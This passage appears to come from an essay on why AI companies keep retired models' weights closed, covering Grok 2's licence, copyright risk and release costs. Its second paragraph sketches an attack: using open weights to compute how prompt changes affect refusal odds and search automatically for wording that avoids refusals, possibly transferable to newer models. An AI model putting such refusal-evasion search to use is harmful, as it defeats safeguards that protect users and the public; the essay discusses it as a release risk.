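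xAI appears to have thought about this. The Grok 2 licence makes users responsible for clearing any copyrights "included or embodied" in the materials, and anyone who sues over alleged infringement by the materials loses the licence. xAI also caps its liability at $100. These terms protect it against people who accept the licence, but an author who never downloaded Grok has agreed to nothing.

Releasing an old model's weights could make current models easier to attack if they resemble it. An attacker with the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt affect the chance of a refusal, and use a program to search for wording that avoids one. Some of those prompts may also work on the newer model. The argument is plausible for Sonnet 4.5, whose successors are still on sale, and weak for Claude 1. Attackers can already practise on other companies' open models, and prompts developed on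 the old weights would still have to get past the separate filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

**The cost of a release** depends on how carefully the developer does it. xAI's page for Grok 2 consists of a few commands and a warning that the download may fail, in which case users should "retry until the download is successful". OpenAI, at the other extreme, ran long safety tests on gpt-oss. A retired model should need less testing than that if stronger open models are available for comparison. Old models may also depend on a company's internal software, which someone would have to rewrite for outsiders. This is a nuisance, but companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford it.

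Legal exposure looks like the most durable of these reasons, because the copyright in a book lasts for decades, while trade secrets lose value as rivals catch up. Publishing the weights might even create a new claim, if a court decided that a model that can reproduce a book contains a copy of it. Even a modest chance of a lawsuit could be enough to deter the developer, since it could not undo the release if it lost and would have little income from the old model to offset the risk. This is an inference from the companies' incentives. They have an obvious reason not to confirm it, since saying that old weights might contain other people's books would help plaintiffs.
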